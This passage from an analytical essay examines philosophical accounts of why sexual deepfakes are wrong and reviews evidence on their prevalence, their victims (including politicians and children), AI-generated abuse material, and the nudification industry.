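Kirkpatrick compares this with a deepfake that copies a pornographic actor's real scene. The maker films a body double repeating the scene frame by frame, then replaces the double's face with the actor's. The result shows only what the actor has really done and already allows the public to watch. Kirkpatrick believes that the maker still wrongs the actor by forging the performance. On Story and Jenkins's view, that the wrong lies in spreading a false picture of someone, the actor would have no complaint. The idea of forgery also appears in debates about law reform. McGlynn and Toparlak's *Creating Sexually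 Explicit Deepfakes* (2024) lists "sexual digital forgery" as one possible replacement for "deepfake porn", because the term presents the maker as someone who steals a likeness.

Performers often find their bodies used in deepfakes with someone else's face. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) concerns performers whose bodies are used without their consent. Few viewers will recognise a performer whose face has been replaced. On Benn's account she can still object, because the footage records her body. Story and Jenkins think that the footage remains truthful about her, since she performed those acts, and that the wrong is the exploitation of her work. Kirkpatrick's account gives her weaker grounds to object, because it is based on the features that identify a person.

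The forged cheque analogy also explains shared deepfakes better than secret ones. The forger steals a chequebook and takes money at a time the owner did not choose, and both acts would be objectionable even if nobody had any special authority over their signature. Kirkpatrick adds that the forger wrongs the owner even if he dies before he can cash the cheque. But that forger meant to pass the cheque off as the owner's, while the man in Öhman's example has no such plan. He is more like a boy who practises his mother's signature in a notebook and then burns it, and it is not obvious that the boy has wronged her.

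Räsänen's apple example raises a problem for this view too. A few years ago someone made a deepfake of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti to show how much AI had improved, and people did not generally think this seriously wrong. If Smith had not agreed, the maker used his likeness without authority, just as the maker of a sexual deepfake would have. Kirkpatrick could reply that this is a minor wrong and that sexual deepfakes are worse because of the harm they do. But there is no harm in Öhman's case, so the lack of authority cannot by itself explain why a secret sexual deepfake seems worse than a secret clip of the same woman eating spaghetti. Kirkpatrick also describes the secret sexual deepfake as an act of subordination. That may well explain the difference, but it is a separate objection from the lack of authority.

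### Depiction and simulation

If people had complete authority over their likeness, they could forbid many acts that seem innocent. Kirkpatrick considers four examples. A customer shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger whose haircut she wants. A hobbyist copies a celebrity's photograph in a realistic oil painting. An animator draws a crude cartoon of a politician in embarrassing situations. Someone looks at a yearbook photograph while having a sexual fantasy.

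He allows all four by distinguishing depiction from simulation. The painter and the animator depict their subjects, using their own perception and skill to interpret them. Deepfake software simulates its subject by using her features to generate a new performance. The customer only refers to a picture, and the person with the yearbook creates nothing outside his imagination.

The haircut is an easy case if the customer shows the hairdresser only the original photograph. But suppose the photograph shows the stranger from the front, and the customer uses an app to generate a side view. The app has processed the stranger's features to produce a picture she never posed for. This seems to count as simulation, and therefore as a wrong, but it is hard to believe it is any worse than showing the hairdresser the original.

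The distinction seems too permissive when applied to the oil painting. A skilled painter could work from a woman's photograph to produce a sexual picture of her as lifelike as any deepfake. This would count as depiction, though she would presumably be no happier to find it than to find a deepfake. Kirkpatrick says that a painting, unlike a deepfake, does not purport to show something the subject did. But he also says that a watermark does not excuse a deepfake, and a deepfake with "fake" written across it does not purport to show something she did either.

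On this view, whether satire requires consent depends on the tool used to make it. An animator may draw a minister lying drunk in a gutter, but if she makes the same joke with a deepfake of his face, she needs permission that he is unlikely to give. Kirkpatrick could reply that making the deepfake without permission is only a pro tanto wrong, which the value of satire sometimes outweighs. He cannot easily say that it does no wrong if everyone gets the joke, since he denies that viewers' understanding settles the matter.

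The yearbook is the most important of the four because Kirkpatrick uses it to answer Öhman. Unlike the man with the yearbook, the man with the deepfake has made a lasting object outside his own mind. That difference is real, but it is unclear why it should matter to the woman if nobody else can ever reach the object. A man who writes his fantasy in a diary has also made a lasting object, and few people would say that he needed her permission. Kirkpatrick would presumably classify the diary as depiction, but then his answer to Öhman depends on the distinction that the oil painting has already put in doubt.

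Images generated from a written description are an even harder case. If a user types in the name of an actress whose face the model learned from photographs, it makes sense to say that the software has used her features. But suppose he wants a picture of a neighbour who is not in the training data, so he describes her from memory and adjusts the description until the result looks exactly like her. The software has processed no photograph of her, and all the information about her came through his own perception, as it would if he had painted her. Kirkpatrick's distinction seems to imply that this picture is permissible but that an identical one made from her photograph is wrong.

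Benn also has difficulty explaining the neighbour's case, because no photograph connects the neighbour to the image. Benn does not settle whether intending to depict someone is enough, though she suggests that a wholly synthetic sexual image can be objectionable if its maker meant the person to be identifiable. Her account may also cover too many people. If training a model never breaks the material connection, everyone whose photographs were used could object to any pornography the model generates, even of people who do not exist.

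Story and Jenkins avoid these problems because they are concerned with the false picture that a deepfake gives of someone, not with how its maker produced it. De Ruiter's test of objection also applies easily to the neighbour, although the right de Ruiter proposes refers to the manipulation of digital data. It seems better to judge the image by what it shows. The neighbour would complain that he had made a realistic sexual picture of her, and her complaint would be no weaker if he told her he had worked from memory. The lifelike sexual painting would then be open to the same objection, but that seems reasonable.

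### Labels and permissions

Telling viewers that a video is fake does not address a woman's complaint that someone used her likeness. Kirkpatrick compares this to admitting a forgery, which does not make the forgery permissible. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes a growing body of scholarship which holds that the central harm of sexual deepfakes is that they are made and circulated without consent, not that they deceive viewers.

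De Ruiter gives labels a larger role, because deception is one of her tests. Some deepfakes need no label. In a campaign against malaria, the footballer David Beckham appeared to speak nine languages, but viewers could tell what they were watching because the voices were clearly not his. If he had objected to the video, however, the fact that it was obviously artificial would not have resolved his objection.

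On Story and Jenkins's view, a label should at least reduce the wrong. Viewers who read it will not believe that the woman did what the video shows, so the video does less to change who she is to them. It may still change this somewhat, since most participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments continued to rely on a deepfake after a warning. Labels are most useful when the only objection is that the video is false. For example, a chef who appears in a deepfake praising a restaurant he dislikes mainly objects that people will believe it, and a clear label would prevent most of them from doing so.

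When the person in a deepfake is dead, someone else has to give permission, if anyone can. De Ruiter would ask the next of kin, who are best placed to know what the dead person wanted, unless that person left instructions. The actor Robin Williams, for example, used his will to forbid commercial use of his voice and image for 25 years after his death. Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives, so the Dalí Foundation authorised the deepfake of him that greets visitors at a museum in Florida. Kirkpatrick allows film-makers to recreate dead actors if they have the relevant permissions, but does not say whose. Benn does not discuss the dead, but she denies that one person can consent to a sexual image on another's behalf, so on her view heirs could not authorise one. Story and Jenkins think that whether it is inherently wrong to share a sexual deepfake of a dead person depends on how long ago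 that person died.

The table compares the four accounts on five cases, assuming that no living person in the deepfake has consented. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from an author's reasoning rather than stated.

| Case | de Ruiter | Story and Jenkins | Benn | Kirkpatrick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sexual deepfake | Wrong, because the person would object* | Worrying, but perhaps not inherently wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
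| Shared and labelled sexual deepfake | Wrong* | Wrong, though the label may make it less serious* | Wrong* | Wrong |
| Exact copy of a performer's real scene | Unclear, because the performer may not object to what it shows* | No tampering, so not wrong for that reason* | Wrong, because a new sexual image needs new consent* | Wrong |
| Harmless comic face swap | Acceptable if the person would not mind, it deceives nobody and the maker means no harm* | Not wrong | Probably acceptable* | Wrong, but perhaps only slightly* |
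| Deepfake of a dead person | Acceptable if the next of kin agree and the person had not forbidden it | If sexual and shared, depends on the time since death | If sexual, wrong unless the person agreed while alive* | Acceptable with the relevant permissions |

### The deadlock over private deepfakes

Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions about the private deepfake may be deadlocked. He contrasts the case with the rape of an unconscious woman who suffers no injury and never finds out. People broadly agree that this is a serious wrong, so failing to explain it counts heavily against any theory. They don't agree in the same way about the private deepfake, and Öhman admitted that he had no data to support his claim that most people would condemn it. Kirkpatrick therefore presents his account as an explanation for those who already believe that the man wronged the woman in the deepfake, not as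 a proof for those who don't.

The disagreement matters less for the law. In practice files can leak, so a legislator could support an offence of making sexual deepfakes without deciding whether making one without consent is wrong in itself.

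## The view that sexual deepfakes help keep women subordinate

Öhman thought his dilemma arises because people consider one man and one video in isolation. His solution borrows a method from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that whether two things are the same depends on why someone is asking. If a hospital closes and a school moves into its building, the building is still the same place for someone who wants directions, but not for someone who needs a doctor.

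Öhman accepts that the hidden deepfake, on its own, is no worse than a sexual fantasy. But he thinks that judging it morally also requires knowing who makes sexual deepfakes, and of whom. Men make most of them, mostly of women, and in his view the practice as a whole helps to reduce women to sexual objects. He considers fantasies different because nearly everyone has them, although he grants that their content may reflect inequality.

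One of Öhman's examples is an all-white American university fraternity that hired black students to pose as slaves at its annual "Old South" ball. The students were willing and well paid, so it is hard to say that the fraternity wronged them individually. Most people who discussed the ball still thought it showed the wrong attitude to slavery. Öhman believes something similar explains why a secret sexual deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush.

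The practice of making sexual deepfakes does not depend on any single video. Öhman compares it to a heap of sand, which is still a heap after someone removes a grain. He concludes that the practice is wrong even though each private deepfake, on its own, is as permissible as a fantasy. People condemn a man who keeps such a video hidden because they cannot ignore the wider practice he takes part in.

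This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to make a particular deepfake. Öhman could say that the maker contributes to a collective harm, as a driver contributes to air pollution that her car alone would not cause. That is a good argument against sharing sexual deepfakes, since shared videos attract viewers and encourage other makers, but a video that nobody else can discover contributes almost nothing. He could say instead that making even a private video expresses contempt for women, but then a contemptuous fantasy would be just as bad.

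The solution also makes the wrong depend on how common a practice is. Öhman considers a man who draws realistic sexual pictures of women he has seen that day and then destroys them. Since men do not commonly use such drawings to oppress women, Öhman sees no reason of this kind to condemn the man, though there might be one in a different society. By the same reasoning, the first person to make a sexual deepfake did nothing wrong unless he was already taking part in some older practice, most obviously pornography.

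### Virtual domination and the argument about pornography

Rini and Cohen focus more on what the maker does to a particular woman. Users of the original Reddit forum casually requested videos of particular actresses performing particular sex acts. In the resulting videos, the women appeared to want whatever the maker had chosen. Rini and Cohen call this "virtual domination", an extreme form of sexual objectification aimed at specific women. They predicted that users would eventually be able to pose the whole figure as they liked, which image models now more or less allow.

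The US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a survivor of sexual assault, made a similar point in a statement from her office. She compared the intention behind sexual deepfakes to that of rape, which she said was about "power, domination, and humiliation".

Rini and Cohen find evidence of this motive in users' requests for specific women, including former girlfriends and acquaintances. That is weak evidence by itself, because people are usually attracted to specific people and often fantasize about them. In a fantasy, the imagined woman also does whatever the man wants. If virtual domination is worse than fantasy, it is probably because the deepfake exists outside his head, where he can show it to other men or to the woman herself.

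The idea goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when the feminist critics Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography confirms men's view of women as playthings. MacKinnon also claimed that pornography is itself an act of subordination, as well as depicting and causing the subordination of women. In 1993 the philosopher Rae Langton defended this claim by pointing out that people often do things by speaking. When a tennis umpire calls "fault", the serve counts as a fault. When the government of a racist state announces that black people may not vote, it ranks them as inferior. Langton argued that pornography could rank women as inferior in the same way if its viewers treat it as an authority on sex. It could also silence women if men learned from it not to recognise a refusal as a refusal.

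Langton's argument is difficult to apply to a single deepfake because it requires the speaker to have authority. A spectator who shouts "fault" does not change the score, and a schoolboy with a nudification app has no more authority over women's standing than the spectator has over the match. A deepfake that only its maker sees does not communicate anything. The argument is more plausible for a large body of sexual deepfakes that many men watch.

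The case against deepfakes avoids one difficulty in the older debate about pornography. Some feminists defend pornography that women make on their own terms, so critics have to weigh the performers' consent against the fact that women in general never agreed to how pornography presents them. Rini and Cohen argue that this conflict doesn't arise with deepfakes, because nobody in them has consented. Someone who sees nothing wrong with ordinary pornography can therefore still object to deepfakes.

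### Deepfakes and older forms of abuse

Mahr treats sexual deepfakes as the latest stage in a long history of using images against women, which includes medieval shame paintings and the intimate photographs that former partners leaked in the 2010s. Deepfakes extend the threat because the abuser no longer needs a real intimate picture. Mahr calls the abuse "visual coercion", meaning the use of images to force a sexual scenario onto someone's identity, often to humiliate the woman or assert power over her. Mahr also calls it symbolic violence, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for domination that works through images and meanings instead of physical force.

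The software can reflect this inequality. The developers of one early nudification app, now defunct, trained it only on pictures of women's bodies, so it could not realistically undress a man. Mahr argues that they assumed their customers would be men who wanted to see women naked. Victims are commonly advised to post fewer pictures or avoid public life. This advice can also reinforce inequality, because women who follow it give up the freedom that the abuse threatens.

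The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub received rape threats after a sexual deepfake of her spread in 2018, although few people believed it was real. Coercion is a good description of her case but not of a hidden deepfake, since nobody can intimidate a woman with a video she will never hear about. Mahr's article is also mainly a theoretical argument supported by individual cases. Whether sexual deepfakes keep women from power is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study by looking at women in politics.

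### How many women in politics are targets

In 2024 the American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress* reported more than 35,000 instances of sexual deepfakes depicting 26 members of the US Congress, including nearly one in six of the women. According to The 19th (2024), an American news outlet, the researchers searched for members' names on 11 websites and found that women were 70 times as likely as men to be targets.

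In November 2026, Paris Hilton, who was campaigning for a bill that would let victims sue, announced that 83 of the 156 women in Congress had sexual deepfakes of them online. *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), from the activist outlet YAC News, presents this as more than triple the 25 women identified in 2024. However, the count came from Hilton's team, which does not appear to have published a study or explained its method. If the team searched more websites or used a broader definition than the 2024 count did, the number could have risen without any increase in the abuse.

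Estimates of how many women politicians are targeted by sexual deepfakes depend heavily on the definition used. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The search found 46 women, or about one in six of the women members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images were still online for only eight members, all of them women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's biography or portrait beside links to nudification tools. Many of the remaining results were traces in search engines, some of which may never have led to an image. Counting only the eight women with images still online lowers the proportion to roughly one woman in 35.

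The difference between men and women is large on either definition. *Who Gets Deepfaked* (Shultz, 2026), the most extensive study, covered 5,872 members of national parliaments across the European Union and 160 websites. It linked one in 14 women to sexual deepfakes, compared with one in 500 men. The odds for women were 33 times those for men after adjustment for age, prominence, politics, migration background and national law. Eight of the nine men linked to deepfakes appeared only in search results whose content could no longer be found. Shultz also searched for 100 invented names. Only seven returned results, and those happened to match the names of real pornographic performers, so the sites were not generating a page for every possible name.

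Women who were ministers or party leaders were more exposed than other women in parliament. This fits Mahr's claim that deepfakes punish women who gain power, but it would also fit if makers simply preferred famous faces. Nine men are too few to show whether fame increases the risk for men as well. An earlier audit of about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, described by the European Digital Media Observatory, found that seniority made little difference.

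### Whether women withdraw from public speech

Ayyub's case is a clear example of a deepfake silencing someone. She had been campaigning for justice after the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl when the video appeared, and people shared it tens of thousands of times. George (2024) recounts in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* that strangers asked Ayyub what she charged for sex, and that she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. She had always considered herself outspoken, but said afterwards that she had "self-censored quite a bit out of necessity".

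George also cites a 2023 thesis by Victoria Rousay on 58 survivors of sexual deepfakes, all of whom had removed or censored some of what they put online. However, survivors who take part in such research may be those whom the abuse affected most. In a survey reported in The Markup (2024), 41 per cent of women aged 18 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid online harassment. That figure covers harassment of every kind, so it cannot show how much deepfakes add.

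Some politicians have spoken out. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Ocasio-Cortez, who says she and other lawmakers have been targets, campaigned for the bill alongside women from both parties. Meloni went to court. But politicians have staff, lawyers and access to journalists. The American Sunlight Project noticed that some of the material about members of Congress quickly disappeared, and called this a "disparity of privilege" because women without their resources would be very unlikely to get such a fast response.

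Studies of serving legislators also miss any women who decide not to stand for election after seeing what happens to female ministers, and these women might matter most. The evidence shows that deepfakes target women in politics far more often than men and that a deepfake can silence an individual woman, but it does not show how many women deepfakes keep out of public life.

### Whether men can be victims too

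Kirkpatrick objects that a sexual deepfake would also wrong a rich and powerful man whom nobody would describe as oppressed. If the wrong consisted entirely in helping to subordinate women, he would have no grounds for complaint.

Öhman anticipates part of this objection. He grants that Bush and Lawrence both have an interest in the video not being made, but considers Lawrence's more legitimate because he thinks mockery of rich, powerful men is not a problem for society. This seems too dismissive. If a man discovers a realistic video of himself in a humiliating sex act, his complaint is about how he has been treated, not about a problem for society, and his wealth doesn't make it unreasonable.

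A better reply is that inequality explains how serious the wrong is, not why it is wrong. Öhman himself mentions hate crimes, which harm both the victim and the victim's group. An attack on a stranger is wrong whatever his race, but a racist attack also makes other people of his race less safe. Similarly, a sexual deepfake could wrong a man and a woman in the same way, but the deepfake of the woman would also be part of a wider pattern of abuse of women.

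The reply also applies to some men. George quotes the writer Nina Schick's warning that, in parts of the world, deepfakes showing men having gay sex could lead to someone losing "their life or liberty". Prejudice against gay men in those places would make the deepfake worse, even if the victim was not gay.

But accepting this reply makes the view less ambitious, because something other than inequality, such as harm or a lack of consent, must then explain the complaint that the man and the woman share. Kirkpatrick can agree, since he regards a secret sexual deepfake as both an act of subordination and an unauthorised use of someone's likeness.

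### Why sex makes a difference

The idea that inequality makes the wrong worse might also help with Räsänen's puzzle about why a sexual deepfake is worse than one of someone eating an apple. People who accept OnlyFans because they think sex is nothing special struggle to explain the difference. If they instead say that sex is special because it is a private expression of love, selling videos of it seems wrong too.

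The puzzle is based on an argument about casual sex and rape that the philosopher David Benatar made in 2002. Benatar argued that people who think of sex as an ordinary pleasure cannot explain why rape is so much worse than forcing someone to eat. Räsänen uses the puzzle to show that people who accept sex work but condemn sexual deepfakes need to explain why, not to defend deepfakes or attack sex work.

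The philosopher Fiona Woollard answered Benatar by appealing to sexual autonomy, a person's control over their own sexual life. She argued that rape is a different kind of act from sex, not merely sex without consent, and that it is worse than other coercion because sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds. Räsänen asks why it matters more. He argues that the reason can't be only that sex involves the body, since grabbing a woman's breasts is worse than grabbing her arm. He concludes that Woollard must think sex is special, which brings back the problem with OnlyFans.

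His own example suggests otherwise. A woman who models topless for money can object when a stranger gropes her, and nobody would call her inconsistent or tell her that it was no worse than having her arm grabbed. She can care a great deal about who touches her breasts without believing that she should keep them covered. Like the comparison with forced marriage, this example answers the charge of inconsistency but doesn't fully explain why control over sex matters so much.

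Stigma may be part of the explanation. People often think less of a woman who appears in a sexual video, but not of one who appears eating an apple. Räsänen replies that if there is nothing wrong with having sex on camera, the fault lies with the people who shame her. He imagines a racist society in which a deepfake of a man talking to someone of another race would ruin his reputation. He suggests that if making this deepfake seems no worse than making one of the man talking to someone of his own race, that is because the wrong lies in the society's racism, not in the video.

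But a person can do wrong by exposing someone to other people's injustice. If you tell a violent father that his daughter has a boyfriend, you do something terrible to her, even though having a boyfriend is not shameful and the father is to blame for his violence. Someone who releases a sexual deepfake knowing how people treat women who appear in such videos is similarly responsible.

Räsänen also considers a deepfake of someone giving a Nazi salute, which could damage a reputation as badly as a sexual deepfake could. He says it is wrong because being a Nazi is wrong. That can't be the whole reason, since an actor who plays a Nazi in a film does nothing wrong. The deepfake is objectionable because it makes an innocent person look like a Nazi, and the effect on their reputation is surely part of what is bad about that.

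Stigma still doesn't fully explain why a sexual deepfake is worse than the apple video. If it were the only difference, the sexual deepfake would be no worse in a society without sexual shame, and Räsänen expects most people to reject that conclusion. He also doubts that many people would think it less wrong to make a sexual deepfake of an OnlyFans model than of Meloni, even though the model's reputation is presumably at less risk.

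Inequality also helps explain why sexual deepfakes of women are worse than deepfakes of women eating apples, which do not help keep women subordinate. Räsänen objects, as Kirkpatrick does, that this would make sexual deepfakes of men permissible. A sexual deepfake of a male prime minister also seems worse than one of him eating an apple, and the subordination of women doesn't explain why. So it is not quite enough to reply that inequality only makes the wrong more serious. Sexual autonomy explains the difference, because men also care who controls their sexual lives. Inequality can then explain why the same loss of control is often worse for a woman.

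The older feminist argument also offers a solution to the puzzle, one that Räsänen overlooks. He assumes that anyone who objects to OnlyFans must think sex should be private and loving. But a follower of MacKinnon could object to both OnlyFans and sexual deepfakes because they help keep women subordinate, without holding any view about love. Feminists who defend pornography made on women's own terms would reply that a woman who decides what to film and who may watch it has the power that a deepfake takes away.

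## How common sexual deepfakes are and what they do to victims

The moral arguments leave several factual questions open, including whether sexual deepfakes keep women out of public life, how many people the abuse reaches, who commits it and what it does to the victims. Statistics on how common the abuse is often seem to contradict each other, usually because they measure different things. Some give the share of deepfakes that are sexual, others the number of sexual deepfakes in existence, and others the share of people who have been targets.

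### Shares and totals

In 2019, the security company Deeptrace reported that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it found online were sexual. George notes that 99 per cent of the people in the sexual videos at the time were actresses or musicians. George also cites a 2023 industry report that put the sexual share of deepfakes at 98 per cent.

Neither number is a good guide to the present. Since then, people have started using image and video models for advertisements, jokes, fraud and political clips, which adds to the total number of deepfakes. Deeptrace also counted only videos, whereas nudification mostly produces still pictures. Even from an accurate share, we could not tell whether the abuse was growing. If sexual deepfakes became ten times as common while other deepfakes became a thousand times as common, the sexual share would fall from 96 per cent to about 19 per cent.

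The total number of sexual deepfakes is harder to establish. George cites a 2023 count of at least 244,625 sexual deepfake videos online, more than 113,000 of which had appeared in the first nine months of that year. She also repeats an estimate that the number of deepfake videos grows by 900 per cent a year. The two figures are inconsistent unless they count different things. If the number grew tenfold each year, about nine in ten of the videos would have been less than a year old, but fewer than half were. Both figures are also out of date. Ding and colleagues report that the chatbot Grok, during the episode at the start of 2026, was generating more than 6,700 images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have produced as many images in about a day and a half as there were videos in the 2023 count.

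Counts of deepfakes on public websites leave out pictures that people share in private chats or keep on their phones, so researchers have to ask people whether they have been targeted to find out how many have.

### Surveys of adults

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports the largest survey. In mid-2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries: the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six in Europe. Eight per cent said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered their face or body without permission to show them nude or in a sexual way.

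The question behind the 8 per cent figure covered deepfakes and also faces crudely pasted onto naked bodies with ordinary editing software. When Umbach and other colleagues asked specifically about deepfakes, in a paper published in 2024, only 1.2 per cent of respondents said that someone had made a nude or sexual one of them. The true figure for 2023 could be higher, since many victims never find out and others may not know how the picture was made. But 8 per cent probably overstates the prevalence of deepfakes several times over. The fieldwork is also more than three years old, and nudification has become much easier since then.

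Men were more likely than women to report an altered image (9.4 per cent compared with 6.6 per cent). This is surprising, because almost all the victims found in searches of public websites, such as Shultz's study of European parliaments, are women.

Both findings could be right. Websites that publish sexual deepfakes cater mainly to men who want to look at women, so they would not show a picture that a man's friends made as a joke or that a blackmailer sent only to him. Umbach and colleagues add that women may be less likely to know that someone has made a deepfake of them, because men often share these images with each other. A blackmailer, by contrast, has to tell his victim about the image. Surveys therefore probably undercount female victims more than male victims, but nobody knows by how much.

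### Surveys of young people

Thorn, an American organisation that develops technology against child sexual abuse, has asked teenagers in two surveys whether, as far as they knew, anyone had ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of them. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, and 6 per cent said yes. The figure was the same for those aged 13 to 17. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in late 2025, and 4 per cent said yes. The fall may be due to chance, since each survey included only about 700 teenagers of that age.

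UNICEF's estimate uses much larger samples. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. UNICEF estimated in *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) that at least 1.2 million children in those countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within the past year. It calculated this total by multiplying each country's rate by its number of children who use the internet. The rate was one in 25 in some of the countries, but some news reports applied that figure more widely. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026), for instance, gave it as the rate for all 11 countries together.

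| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, mid-2023 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | A sexual image made by digital alteration, since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Thorn, autumn 2024 | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20 | A deepfake nude, ever | 6% |
| Thorn, late 2025 | 657 Americans aged 13–17 | A deepfake nude, ever | 4% |
| UNICEF, published 2026 | About 11,000 internet users aged 12–17 in 11 countries | A sexual deepfake, in the past year | 4% in some countries |

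A few false answers can easily distort a survey of a rare experience. If two in every hundred teenagers ticked "yes" by mistake or for fun, half of the 4 per cent in Thorn's later survey would be false. Thorn screened out inattentive respondents, but some of its results still look odd. In the 2024 survey the rate was 10 per cent among boys aged 13 and 14, compared with 4 per cent among girls that age. The group included only 146 boys, and Thorn says the result needs further investigation. An undercount is just as likely, because teenagers can only report pictures they know about.

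Asking teenagers about other people produces higher numbers. In 2023, 11 per cent of the American minors Thorn surveyed thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, while only 2 per cent in each of the later surveys admitted to making one themselves. According to George, nearly half of American high school students have heard of deepfakes depicting classmates. Some of those who make deepfakes no doubt keep quiet, but everyone in a school can hear about a single incident, so hearsay makes the problem look more widespread than it is.

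### Deepfakes in schools

One incident can still disrupt a whole school. In February 2024, AI-generated nude pictures of students appeared at Beverly Vista Middle School in Beverly Hills, California. Many parents and officials were horrified, but The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) quotes a 14-year-old elsewhere in the state who thought the only shocking thing was "that people are shocked". Later that year, a similar scandal shut down a school in Pennsylvania, where parents sued because the school had not reported the images for months. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students remove their photographs from the yearbook.

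Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report that identified nearly 90 affected schools and 600 students around the world. Survey estimates are far higher. The United States has roughly 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so a rate of 4 per cent would mean about 800,000 victims there. Even if most of the "yes" answers were mistaken, the cases that become public must be a small fraction of the total.

### Fabricated child abuse material

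Child-protection organisations count material instead of victims. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) describes this as a rise of 14 per cent. Videos alone rose from 13 to more than 3,400, an increase of over 26,000 per cent. A headline in The Independent, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, gives a much steeper overall rise for the same year because its figure refers to reports instead of individual images and videos.

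Offenders seem to have moved from pictures to video. A 14 per cent rise to 8,029 items in 2025 implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images then fell by about a third, to about 4,600 in 2025, while videos multiplied. The AI videos were also more extreme than other videos, with 65 per cent in the gravest category in British law compared with 43 per cent, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026).

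AI material is still a small part of what the IWF deals with. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of every kind in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). But the amount of AI material is growing. In October 2026 the IWF announced that more AI-made images of child sexual abuse had surfaced between January and June than in all of 2025. All these figures depend on where its analysts look and what they find, so they are better evidence of a trend than of the total amount.

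The American figures are easier to misread because reports connected with generative AI don't always concern AI-generated material. NCMEC, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, collects reports of suspected abuse from technology companies and the public. Its reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after checking the data it used to train its own models. According to Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, all of Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of the year concerned known images of real victims, not AI-generated material. Just over 7,000 of NCMEC's 2025 reports were about users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and another 30,000 or so were about users who had tried to generate it. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports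 of all kinds that year, according to its announcement *The work never stops* (2026).

### How a fabricated image harms a real child

A fabricated sexual image most obviously harms a child when that child appears in it. Someone can make the image from an innocent photograph, and the victim then has to face classmates and relatives just as if it were real. According to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), the AI videos its analysts find often include real, recognisable children.

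Some of those children were abused years ago. Thorn warns that adults use AI to make new images of past victims, showing them in scenes that never took place. This also undermines one of the main methods of removing the material. Companies find and delete copies automatically by comparing files with a database of digital fingerprints taken from known abuse images. A newly generated image has no fingerprint in the database until someone discovers the image and adds it. Because offenders can keep making new images, a victim can no longer hope that companies will eventually recognise every picture of her.

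Children can be involved in sexual deepfakes without being recognisable in them. Some of the non-consensual images in public training collections show child abuse, and Amazon's reports show that company data has the same problem. If a model learns from a record of a child's abuse, the child has reason to object to that use, whatever the model later produces. It is much harder to say how far any particular output depends on that child. Benn's account of the connection between photographs and generated images has the same difficulty.

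UNICEF argues that the material does damage even when it shows no identifiable child, because it normalises abuse, increases demand and makes it harder for police to find children who need help. The effect on police work is the easiest to demonstrate. Thorn reports that there is still no reliable way to distinguish generated abuse images from photographs, so an investigator may spend weeks searching for a child who does not exist. The claims about normalisation and demand are plausible but harder to test, because offenders are difficult to study. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) draws on its analysts' experience and on offenders' conversations on the dark web. These sources can show what offenders want, but not how many would have acted differently without AI.

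### The businesses behind nudification

Nudification has become an industry that depends on many ordinary companies. Ding and colleagues divide the technologies involved into 11 categories, which cover making, spreading, finding, hosting and selling the images.

Making sexual deepfakes begins with the collections of pictures that developers use to train image models. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can train it further on pictures of a particular person or on pornography. Software-sharing platforms have hosted almost 35,000 such variants designed to imitate real people, most of them sexual. Most customers use a website or app rather than dealing with a model directly, and the companies that run these services generally do not disclose which model they use.

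Customers find the services through advertisements on social media, search engines and app stores. The research company Graphika followed 34 providers, whose websites had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph. People had downloaded these apps 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Many of those people may have wanted the apps for something else, so the download figure doesn't show how many people abused them. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after the press reported on them.

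The Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited 85 nudification websites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivered content for 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Card companies and payment services process payments, though some sites accept cryptocurrency. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes how online forums help beginners with technical problems and let buyers commission images from more experienced makers.

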